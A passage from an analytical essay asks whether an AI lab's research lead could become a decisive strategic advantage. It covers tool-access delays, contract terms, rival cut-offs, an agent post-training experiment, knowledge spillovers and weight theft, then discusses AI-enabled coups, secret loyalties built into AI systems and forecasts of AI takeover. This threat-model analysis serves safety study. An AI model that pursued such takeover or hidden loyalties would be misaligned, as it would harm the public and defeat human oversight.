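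### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose two laboratories start with the same chips and equally good staff. The leader's internal model gives it a research multiplier of 2, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months. The tools it sells are three months older than the ones it uses. Three months is half the doubling time, so the older tools have an excess of 1/√2, or about 0.7, and give a follower that buys them a multiplier of about 1.7.

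If both multipliers stayed the same for a year, the leader would make 2 years of normal progress and the follower 1.7. The follower would lose 0.3 years of ground, compared with 1.0 if it had no AI. If the excess over normal progress keeps doubling during the year, the follower loses 0.63 years with the tools and 2.16 without AI, so the tools still prevent about 70 per cent of the loss.

Buying the tools also limits the leader's lead in time. At any moment, the follower's research runs as fast as the leader's did three months earlier, so a follower that started level is at worst repeating the leader's progress three months late. If the excess keeps doubling, the follower with the bought tools ends the year less than two months behind, while one without any AI would need 26 months to reach the leader's level.

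The table shows the follower's multiplier when the leader's is 2.

| Age of the tools on sale | If the excess doubles every six months | If it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.89 | 1.79 |
| 3 months | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 6 months | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Most followers also have models of their own, which makes the leader's tools less valuable to them. With a six-month doubling time, a follower whose best model is six months behind the leader's already gets a multiplier of 1.5 from that model. Buying the leader's tools raises the multiplier to 1.7, which adds about 0.2 years of normal progress a year, compared with 0.7 for a follower that has no model. A follower only two months behind has a better model than anything the leader sells. The option to buy therefore matters a lot to developers that are far behind, but very little in a race between two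 laboratories a few weeks apart.

### How long the leader keeps a model to itself

The three months in the example are an assumption. In a chart of how much code its engineers produce, Anthropic distinguishes internal access to Claude Mythos Preview from the model's release. Its staff were already using the model in March 2026, and it published the system card in April, which suggests a delay of at least several weeks. METR examined three unreleased models at Anthropic, so the company can have more than one model that outsiders cannot buy.

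A fixed delay amounts to a larger gap in progress as research speeds up. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research runs at 10 times the normal pace in June 2027 and 50 times in September. A follower with three-month-old tools would work at a fifth of the leader's pace by September. It might still be only three months behind, but the leader would have made about six years of normal progress in those three months.

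The leader can also sell a weaker model than the one it uses, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. A customer's tools would then be worse than one would expect from their release date.

### What the contracts forbid

The leader's contract terms may bar a rival laboratory from buying the speed-up. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* (January 2026 version) say a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (June 2025 version) is narrower. It bars customers from using the models' output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". An older version, the *Business Terms* (2023), allowed customers to build models that mainly classify or organise data.

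Suppose an engineer at a rival laboratory asks an agent bought from Anthropic or OpenAI to write the code for a training run. On a plain reading, both companies' contracts forbid this, because the code is output that helps to develop a competing model. If the agent instead designs the screens of the rival's chatbot app, Anthropic's wording seems to forbid that too, because the app is a competing product. OpenAI's wording seems to allow it, because the screens are not an AI model.

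But these terms are hard to enforce. The seller can see an account and its requests, but it can't easily tell which model the resulting code will help to train. Engineers may also reach the leader's model through another company's software. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, from August 2026, Elon Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. That violation involved training on OpenAI's outputs rather than using its coding agents, but it shows that a contract alone doesn't always stop a competitor.

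### When sellers cut off a rival

In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, the interface that lets a customer's software call a model. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. It also said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools leading up to GPT-5's launch. So even one of the strongest laboratories, with good models of its own, found a rival's tools worth using.

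A month later, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. Before that, a Chinese developer could have bought access through a foreign subsidiary.

In January 2026, xAI's staff reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. One of xAI's founders reportedly told them that this would hurt their productivity but also push xAI to build its own coding tools. If the report is accurate, xAI had been using a competitor's model to speed up its work, and losing access hurt its productivity.

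In the best-documented case, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August that year. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its contract with Cursor also gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

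The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including the flagship, Astra. Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

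In the Cursor dispute, the seller had stated a reason to distrust a rival and had a contractual right to leave, but it chose to keep selling. The dispute was about a product that serves many outside developers, so it doesn't show whether SpaceX's own AI researchers may use Astra to build the next Grok.

None of these cut-offs left a follower without a source of good tools. When xAI lost access to Claude, it could still use other sellers' models or its own. These were tolerable substitutes because the leading companies' tools were close in quality, but they might not be if one company were far ahead.

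### Releases to selected customers

A leader can choose its customers instead of selling to everyone and then looking for rule-breakers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies with a lot of computing power could keep their most powerful models to themselves or limit who gets them. Epoch was concerned about rivals training on a model's outputs, but denying researchers access also prevents them from using the model as a research agent.

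Companies also have security reasons to restrict access to their models. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find such flaws before attackers do. A model that good at finding vulnerabilities is dangerous in the wrong hands. It is also a good research agent, so restricting it for security reasons would slow down followers too, whether or not the company wanted that.

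The restrictions have been looser in practice. OpenAI mentioned its responsibility for how people use Astra as one reason for leaving Cursor, but the December agreement gives more developers and businesses access to Astra. An outside research group was already running Astra as an autonomous agent in September.

### What bought agents did in RSI Arena

That group's experiment is the most direct public evidence of what a follower could buy. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models each build an assistant. The models came from ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and none was a Claude model. The group accessed them through the developers' own APIs or through a marketplace for model access.

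Each agent started from the same base model, a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA with about 30 billion parameters. A base model can continue a text but doesn't yet answer questions usefully, and turning it into an assistant is called post-training. The agents had six days, $300 to spend on their own model calls, and 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). They chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. People kept the shared computers running and judged the results.

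Huang and colleagues compared the agents' models with an assistant that NVIDIA had already post-trained from the same base model. On one test of general knowledge, the base model scored 34 and NVIDIA's assistant scored 64, so an agent's model that scored 49 would have closed half the gap. The table gives the median share of the gap that each agent closed across 12 benchmarks. The human ratings come from blind comparisons between pairs of answers and are adjusted for the answers' length and formatting.

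| Agent | Share of the gap closed | Human rating | Cost of model calls | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1,095 | $288 | 761 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 1,002 | $16 | 613 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1,024 | $45 | 932 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1,038 | $299 | 303 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 938 | $127 | 1,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 1,025 | $53 | 974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 981 | $7 | 19 |
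| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 887 | $116 | 999 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 982 | $51 | 666 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 934 | $49 | 637 |
| NVIDIA's own assistant | 100% | 1,094 | – | – |

All ten agents produced a working assistant. People rated Astra's assistant level with NVIDIA's after an adjustment for style, but NVIDIA's was ahead without it (1,182 against 1,161). The agents then had three more days to improve their assistants, using people's votes on the first versions. Astra's went from closing 76 per cent of the gap to closing 87 per cent, but the median agent gained two points. In 65 later direct comparisons, people preferred NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and Astra's 18 times.

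So a follower could already buy an agent that runs a standard post-training project for days without anyone telling it what to do next. This is useful engineering, but it's far from the work that decides who leads. The base model was small, and the agents relied heavily on public data and published methods. Each agent ran only once, so some of the differences between them may be luck. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how long a human team would have taken with or without the agents, so their results can't be converted into a research multiplier. NVIDIA's assistant answered with its extended reasoning switched off, which made it easier to match.

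### The price of thousands of agents

To match the leader's speed-up, a follower would need far more than one agent. Astra's model calls in the first stage cost $288 over six days, or about $2 an hour. At that rate, running 10,000 agents all year would cost about $175 million. Anthropic reports much higher costs for a safety research project, in which Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 agents would cost almost $2 billion a year.

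The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the agents in RSI Arena spent much of their time waiting for training jobs and Anthropic's figure may include the computing power for experiments. Still, at these rates a well-funded follower could probably afford thousands of agents. The 200,000 copies that OpenBrain runs in AI 2027 would cost between $3.5 billion and $39 billion a year, and an order that large would be very hard to hide from the seller.

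The leader has a price advantage as well, since it runs its own agents at cost. If it charges customers twice what the agents cost to run, a follower with the same budget can run half as many agents.

The agents cost less than the computing power for their experiments. Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole study would have cost about $47,000 with rented chips, or a little over $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, Astra's experiments would have cost about $2,500, more than eight times as much as its model calls. The agents' results were not clearly related to how many GPU-hours they used, but the agents were working on a small model with known methods. For research that needs large experiments, a follower with few chips could buy plenty of agents but lack the computing power to run their experiments.

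### What the tools don't include

The leader's researchers also have years of internal code, records of failed experiments, and colleagues who know why an earlier run crashed, none of which a customer gets by buying the agent.

RSI Arena shows how much time an agent can lose without a tested training system. GLM-5.3 spent about seven hours on memory errors before it replaced a widely used training program with its own, which ran about seven times faster. Kimi K3 took 13 hours to get past setup and memory problems. Step 5 Preview found that two of its new models were unchanged copies, because training had crashed but the system had recorded the jobs as complete. A tested system would have prevented many of these problems, and the leader's agents would start with one.

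Other frontier developers have such systems too, so this disadvantage is greatest for newcomers. The agents can also build some of what is missing. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. A follower could use an agent it bought to work on its own code in the same way.

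Weco AI, a small company, has done something similar for research agents. It spent two years developing an agent that improves other people's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weco then used two models anyone could buy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to develop a better one. The company started with a stripped-down agent. Claude proposed changes to its harness, the code around a model that controls how it searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work. Each new version attempted a set of research tasks using Gemini, and it replaced the current version only if it did better on data it had not seen.

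In eight days, the system tried 99 changes and kept seven, raising the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that people had built scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks. But Claude proposed its changes by working inside the agent that had taken two years to build, so the process drew on the company's know-how from the start. Two further runs kept only two and four changes. The experiment also did not change the underlying models, so it shows that a follower can catch up on harnesses with bought models, but not that the follower could build a better model that way.

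### The alternatives to buying

If every seller refused, a follower could use its own model or one with open weights, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro all have open weights. In RSI Arena, GLM closed 52 per cent of the gap for about a sixth of what Astra's model calls cost. It did better than the closed models from SpaceX, Meta and Google, though two of those three used far fewer GPU-hours. Astra was well ahead of all of them, so a follower that lost access to it would have got noticeably worse results.

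A follower that depends on open models is delayed by however far those models trail the leader's internal one. If they trailed by nine months, the follower's multiplier in the first example would be about 1.35 instead of 1.7. It would lose 0.65 years of normal progress a year, still much less than the full year it would lose without AI. The leader can't withdraw a model that followers have already downloaded, so open models guarantee followers a minimum speed-up even if the leader refuses to sell to them. That minimum will keep rising only if developers continue to release strong models openly. Epoch AI notes that companies often change their minds about this, and gives Meta as an example.

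Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's products or copy the leader's ideas and weights, which would help them even if they never ran the leader's agents.

### Revenue or exclusivity

A leader that sells its research tools earns money to buy chips but gives up some of its lead. If a follower's own model is six months behind, the leader's tools raise that follower's multiplier from 1.5 to 1.7. For each year the follower uses the tools, the leader's lead over it ends up 0.2 years of normal progress smaller than it would be without the sale.

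If the leader refused to sell its tools to anyone, it would lose revenue and could buy fewer chips. By Greenblatt's rough rule for labour and chips, having a fifth fewer chips would slow its progress by about 10 per cent. At a multiplier of 2, that is also 0.2 years of normal progress a year. The leader would therefore gain by withdrawing its tools only if doing so reduced its chips by less than about a fifth.

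Keeping the tools exclusive becomes more valuable as AI contributes more. If the leader's multiplier is 10, the same follower gets 5.5 from its own model and 7.4 from the leader's tools. The leader could then stop selling, lose over a third of its chips, and still be in a better position than if it had kept selling. These thresholds depend on Greenblatt's guess and leave out everything else the leader might want the money for, but they show why a company that sells freely today might stop later.

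A company that lives on sales of AI would probably lose far more than a third of its chips if it stopped selling altogether. Google could stop more easily because it has other large businesses. Refusing only rivals costs the others much less, because rivals are a small part of the market. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in 2025. Even that can be expensive when the companies depend on each other. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays a guess by TechCrunch that OpenAI kept supplying Grok Build because it wanted more revenue before going public. The same report suggests that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres, as Anthropic does for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

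Competition also discourages companies from refusing to sell. If two companies have equally good agents and one withdraws its own, followers buy from the other, so the first company loses revenue without holding them back. A leader would have much more reason to stop selling once no other company offered anything close, its research multiplier was high and it no longer needed customers to pay for its chips. OpenBrain is roughly in this position when it keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for itself. A chip shortage could lead a company to stop selling sooner, if its chips were more useful to it running its own research agents than serving customers.

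The leader wouldn't have to stop selling completely. If the leader in the first example kept each new model to itself for six months instead of three, the multiplier its tools offer a follower would fall from 1.7 to 1.5. A follower whose own model was six months behind would then gain nothing from buying the tools, but most other customers would still find them worth paying for.

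## How discoveries, staff and model weights reach followers

A leader's discoveries can reach followers even if it refuses to sell its research tools. Its researchers publish papers and change jobs, its products contain hints about how it made them, and spies or dishonest employees can copy its files. A follower that learns of a method this way still has to get it working and train a model with it, but that usually takes far fewer resources than finding the method.

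### From published papers to stolen files

Google researchers published the design of the Transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released GPT, its first language model built on that design. Published code can make copying easier still. After NVIDIA released its code for training large language models, a graduate student who had replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 said a high school student could do the same with that code and enough money. The leading companies now publish much less about their best models, so followers learn less from publications.

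People who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings matter and which experiments have already failed. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that AI skills are especially likely to spread through job moves, because people learn them by working at well-equipped firms. Amodei and several colleagues, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that METR's data include an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so the founders built their own model from scratch in less than two years. A rival that already had chips and a training system could use a new hire's knowledge much sooner.

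A working product can reveal a secret even if its developer does not publish the method. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, when it announced the model, but several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. As the AI 2027 forecasters argued about R1, measuring delays from an announcement understates OpenAI's lead.

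Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it, an effect Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. This happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came close to reproducing the system within seven months. Its version scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90, and may have used half the computing power.

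Followers can also train on the answers a rival's model gives, from the day it is released. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (small pieces of text) this way. About 4 billion were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models.

In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a private account over about a year, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Model weights can spread much faster. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Because many people already had the model, leaking it was much easier than the theft in the AI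 2027 scenario, where Chinese spies take weights from OpenBrain's guarded servers.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper lists 44 ways for an attacker to get a company's methods. The experts consulted for it thought that human spying and mistakes by staff were serious risks even with the least capable attackers. But a thief who steals a method still has to train a model with it, while stolen weights are a finished model, from which the thief may also be able to work out some of the methods.

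### How large a gap spillovers allow

A simple equation shows how spillovers limit the leader's advantage. Let L be the leader's capability and F the follower's:

dL/dt = g1 × L

dF/dt = g2 × F + s × (L − F)

The leader grows at rate g1, and the follower would grow at rate g2 on its own. The follower also closes the gap between them at rate s, which stands for spillovers. The ratio L/F stops changing when both grow at the same percentage rate, so g2 + s × (L/F − 1) has to equal g1. This gives:

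L/F = 1 + (g1 − g2)/s

With g1 = 2, g2 = 1 and s = 2 a year, the ratio settles at 1.5. If the follower's capability is then 100, the leader's is 150. The follower gains 100 a year from its own research and another 100 from spillovers (twice the gap of 50), so it grows at a rate of 2, the same as the leader, even though its own research is only half as fast. If the two start level, the ratio reaches 1.46 after a year.

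Without spillovers, the ratio would grow forever. Even a small s eventually stops the growth, though the ratio may be very high by then. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about developers with small computing budgets. If frontier companies keep their innovations secret, these developers catch up much more slowly, but they still catch up in the long run provided some progress is shared.

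The ratio becomes larger if AI speeds up research but not spillovers. At s = 2, a piece of the leader's knowledge takes six months on average to reach the follower. If both laboratories do research ten times as fast and that delay stays the same, the difference between their growth rates rises from 1 to 10, and the ratio settles at 6.

Faster research would also shorten part of the delay. If the follower hears about a discovery after three months and spends another three getting the method to work, a tenfold increase in research speed would cut the delay from six months to 3.3. That raises s to about 3.6. The last column of the table shows how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level.

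| Change from the first example | g1 | g2 | s | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 months |
| Research 3 times as fast at both | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 months |
| Research 10 times as fast at both | 20 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 months |
| The same, with part of the delay shortened | 20 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 months |
| Research and spillovers 10 times as fast | 20 | 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.2 months |
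| Research 10 times as fast at the leader only | 20 | 1 | 2 | 10.5 | 1.4 months |

The time lead is shorter than at the start in every row after the first, even where the leader's AI is several times further ahead. A leader with six times the follower's capability would have only about a month to use that advantage.

All these rates are illustrative. Gan uses a similar spillover term in which the follower closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month, or roughly s = 1.3 a year, but chose that rate to produce an assumed catch-up time. To measure s, researchers would have to separate the effects of job moves, joint research and informal contacts. *The network advantage* (2026), a study of AI patents, says this requires data on individual firms or inventors. The equation also treats all knowledge as equally easy to copy, but a follower might learn a training trick in a week and never find out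 how the leader prepared its data.

### Who gains more from copying

Some spillovers don't narrow the gap. If a published idea adds 0.5 to both growth rates in the first example, they become 2.5 and 1.5, and the ratio stays at 1.5. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tests whether a method of catching up helps the follower more than the leader, since only those methods narrow the gap. It applies the test to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. For instance, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

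Copying discoveries does little to help followers catch up. The leading companies also read their followers' papers and study their open models, and they can pay more for staff. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research themselves.

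Epoch AI guesses that followers who train on the leader's outputs need several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It thinks developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up at the frontier, but it says its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

This is a good argument against expecting spillovers to make up for a severe shortage of chips. It matters less for a follower that has as many chips as the leader and is only a few months behind. That follower mainly lacks ideas, and it can learn more from the leader than the leader can learn from it. Even so, more contact doesn't always help the weaker side. *The network advantage* warns that policies to connect regions for AI research could widen the gap between them, because some regions benefit much more from the connections than others.

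### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions in the November 2026 report were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that it can't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hide.

Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

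Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* expresses doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce" in their algorithms. Its evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. But some of those developers may have trained on the closed models' outputs, which would let them come close without knowing the leader's methods. The evidence also comes from released models, while the models behind much of Anthropic's measured speed-up are still internal, so rivals have no product to study.

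Anthropic's redactions are some evidence that it has secrets worth keeping, because they made a report on its own progress less convincing. They don't show how much those secrets would help a rival, since a company about to sell shares may remove anything that looks sensitive without checking whether anyone could use it.

### Secrets in an automated laboratory

Automation could make secrets easier to keep. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. The first three of their five security levels are feasible for an ordinary company, but the top two would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. These measures would slow a laboratory that depends on people exchanging ideas. If agents made most of the discoveries, the laboratory could impose such rules on a much smaller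 staff, and the agents would not spread secrets by attending conferences or taking jobs with a rival.

The knowledge that departing staff take with them would also go out of date sooner. If a laboratory works at ten times the normal pace, an engineer who joins a follower three months after leaving brings knowledge that is two and a half years of normal progress behind the laboratory's current work. That could still be valuable to a distant follower, but much less so to a close one.

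For now, AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers, as METR found, so a large number of employees presumably still know things a rival would want.

Automation could also make secrets easier to rediscover. If a discovery takes ten months of normal research, a follower whose AI multiplies its research speed by 5 would need two months to make it without help. With a hint about what worked that saves 80 per cent of the search, it would need only 12 days. The hint might just be news that the leader has succeeded, as with o1. A follower with no research AI would need two months even with the hint, and one without enough chips for the necessary experiments might never make the discovery.

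Secrecy therefore works best against followers that are already far behind. A leader would have to hide even the direction of its research from a close rival with good agents and plenty of chips, and a new product can reveal that direction. The leader could hold back the product, but it would lose the revenue.

An automated laboratory also has more to lose from a single theft. Its servers hold all of its agents' code, experiment records and discussions, including much of what human researchers would have kept in their heads. A thief who copied those files along with the model's weights would have both the leader's discoveries and the AI researcher that made them, and would need only enough chips to run it.

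## When a capability gap would be decisive

A leader that keeps its discoveries secret and its weights safe still has only a very good AI in a data centre. The last premise of the argument is that the leader can turn this AI into power that nobody else can counter. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what meets this standard depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may need to be safe from every attack, including future ones. A state that could destroy its rivals but would not survive their retaliation does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

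Several weaker positions can look like a decisive advantage. A company with 90 per cent of AI sales dominates its market, but its government can still tax it, break it up or seize its data centres. The United States has the strongest armed forces in the world and still can't dictate to Russia or China, because both could answer with nuclear weapons. A country that alone has a new weapon has a temporary monopoly, and gains only what it can achieve before its rivals have the weapon too. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, that the best companies would soon be too far ahead to catch, describes market dominance at most. But as Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much thinking about AI policy assumes that a sufficiently better AI would be enough for world domination.

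### The leader has to finish in time

Suppose a leader is three months ahead and has just built an AI that could, given time, win it a decisive advantage. The conversion time is how long the leader would need to turn the AI into that advantage, through steps such as breaking into computers, winning over officials, making weapons or building factories.

If conversion takes one month, the leader finishes with two months to spare, and the follower never gets to use an equally good AI. If conversion takes two years, the follower has that AI after three months, when the leader still has 21 months to go. The follower could carry out the same plan and finish in month 27. But it only has to stop the leader, which may be much easier. If it can build a deterrent in six months, it is safe by month nine. So the leader succeeds only if:

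conversion time < time lead + time the follower then needs to build a defence

A follower that already has nuclear weapons may not need to match the leader's AI at all.

A large capability gap helps the leader by shortening the conversion, but only the research part of it. Suppose the two years consist of 18 months of design work and six months of construction and physical tests. At a research multiplier of 50, the design work takes 11 days, but the construction and tests still take six months, twice the leader's time lead.

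The leader could also attack the follower first to gain time. Suppose it attacks after one month, when the follower has two months of work left. To finish a two-year conversion before the follower catches up, the leader would have to slow the follower by more than 90 per cent for the whole period. In AI 2027, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by up to 40 per cent, which would extend the two months of work to only 3.3 months.

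### Conquests, coups and superintelligence

Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to favour a single project, with "fast" measured against the usual gap between competitors. In the past technology races he looked at, such as those for the atomic bomb and satellites, the runner-up was typically a month to a few years behind. A takeoff of days or weeks would therefore probably have one winner, and a takeoff of many years would have several. If a takeoff lasts months, either could happen.

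In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano doubted that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world without a sudden change in which resources matter (*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace, 2014). The group was discussing an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. But if AI research became the most valuable thing in the world overnight, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then have 90 per cent.

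The budgets in that estimate are out of date. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that spent that much in a year would need about a 120-fold gain, rather than a 10,000-fold one, to reach the same output. Christiano's point about confiscation still holds, and governments now watch these companies much more closely.

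A small force can sometimes win without outproducing its opponents. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Other members of the reading group objected that the Spaniards had many local allies, took rulers hostage and brought diseases to which they were immune. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between groups of people, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he added the example of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean with at most a few thousand men and no comparable help from disease.

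These conquests are good evidence that modest advantages in weapons and experience can defeat a much larger opponent, but weaker evidence about a race. Cortés needed more than two years, and he could take that long because the Aztecs were not within three months of making their own guns and ships. He had one rival with the same weapons, a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest him in 1520. Cortés captured its commander and recruited most of the men. A leading laboratory might likewise absorb a follower instead of staying ahead of it, as OpenBrain does when the president closes its American rivals.

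A coup could have a much shorter conversion time, because the plotters take over a state that already has an army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for many soldiers and officials to cooperate, which has long been an obstacle to coups. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AIs that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to an AI that is far better than any other at hacking, strategy and persuasion.

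Only the method that relies on sole access depends directly on a lead over other laboratories, and a trailing laboratory's AI could help the government detect the plot. The other methods require the armed forces to have already handed a lot of control to AI, which would take years and be hard to hide. A successful coup would also give the plotters control of only one country. But if that country were the United States, they would control most of the leading laboratories and their chips.

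The warnings that followed METR's report in November 2026 were mostly about AI systems taking power for themselves. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra as expecting that AIs produced by the feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until security and alignment were much better.

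Both know the field well, but these are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, and most of the evidence behind them concerns the speed of research. METR did not study how long it takes to turn research into weapons. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear AI takeover expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The warnings also give little support to the idea that one laboratory could dominate the others, because a leader that lost control of its AI would lose along with everybody else.

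### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had the bomb, and it did not come to dominate the world.

One explanation is that turning the American nuclear monopoly into a decisive advantage would have taken too long. The Americans had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. A member of the reading group suggested that they could still have attacked Soviet cities and kept making more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. He thought that losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

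Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, thinks the advantage was real and the Americans chose not to use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947, a plan Alexander finds monstrous but logically sound. Bostrom argues that a government that saw a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world and a 50 per cent chance of destruction would probably decline the bet, but an AI with different goals might take it.

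The historical record doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, the Americans' four-year lead, 16 times as long as three months, did not bring domination, so a lead in technology is not enough by itself. The comparison is less helpful on what a superintelligence could do, because an atomic bomb can destroy a city but can't run one, find a way around the enemy's defences or design the next bomb. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might even change a foreign government without bloodshed. He calls it a decisive advantage "in the same sense as nukes", which is a weaker claim than it sounds, given that nuclear weapons did not let the Americans dominate.

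### Defenders with AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He finds this inconsistent with the scenario's cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

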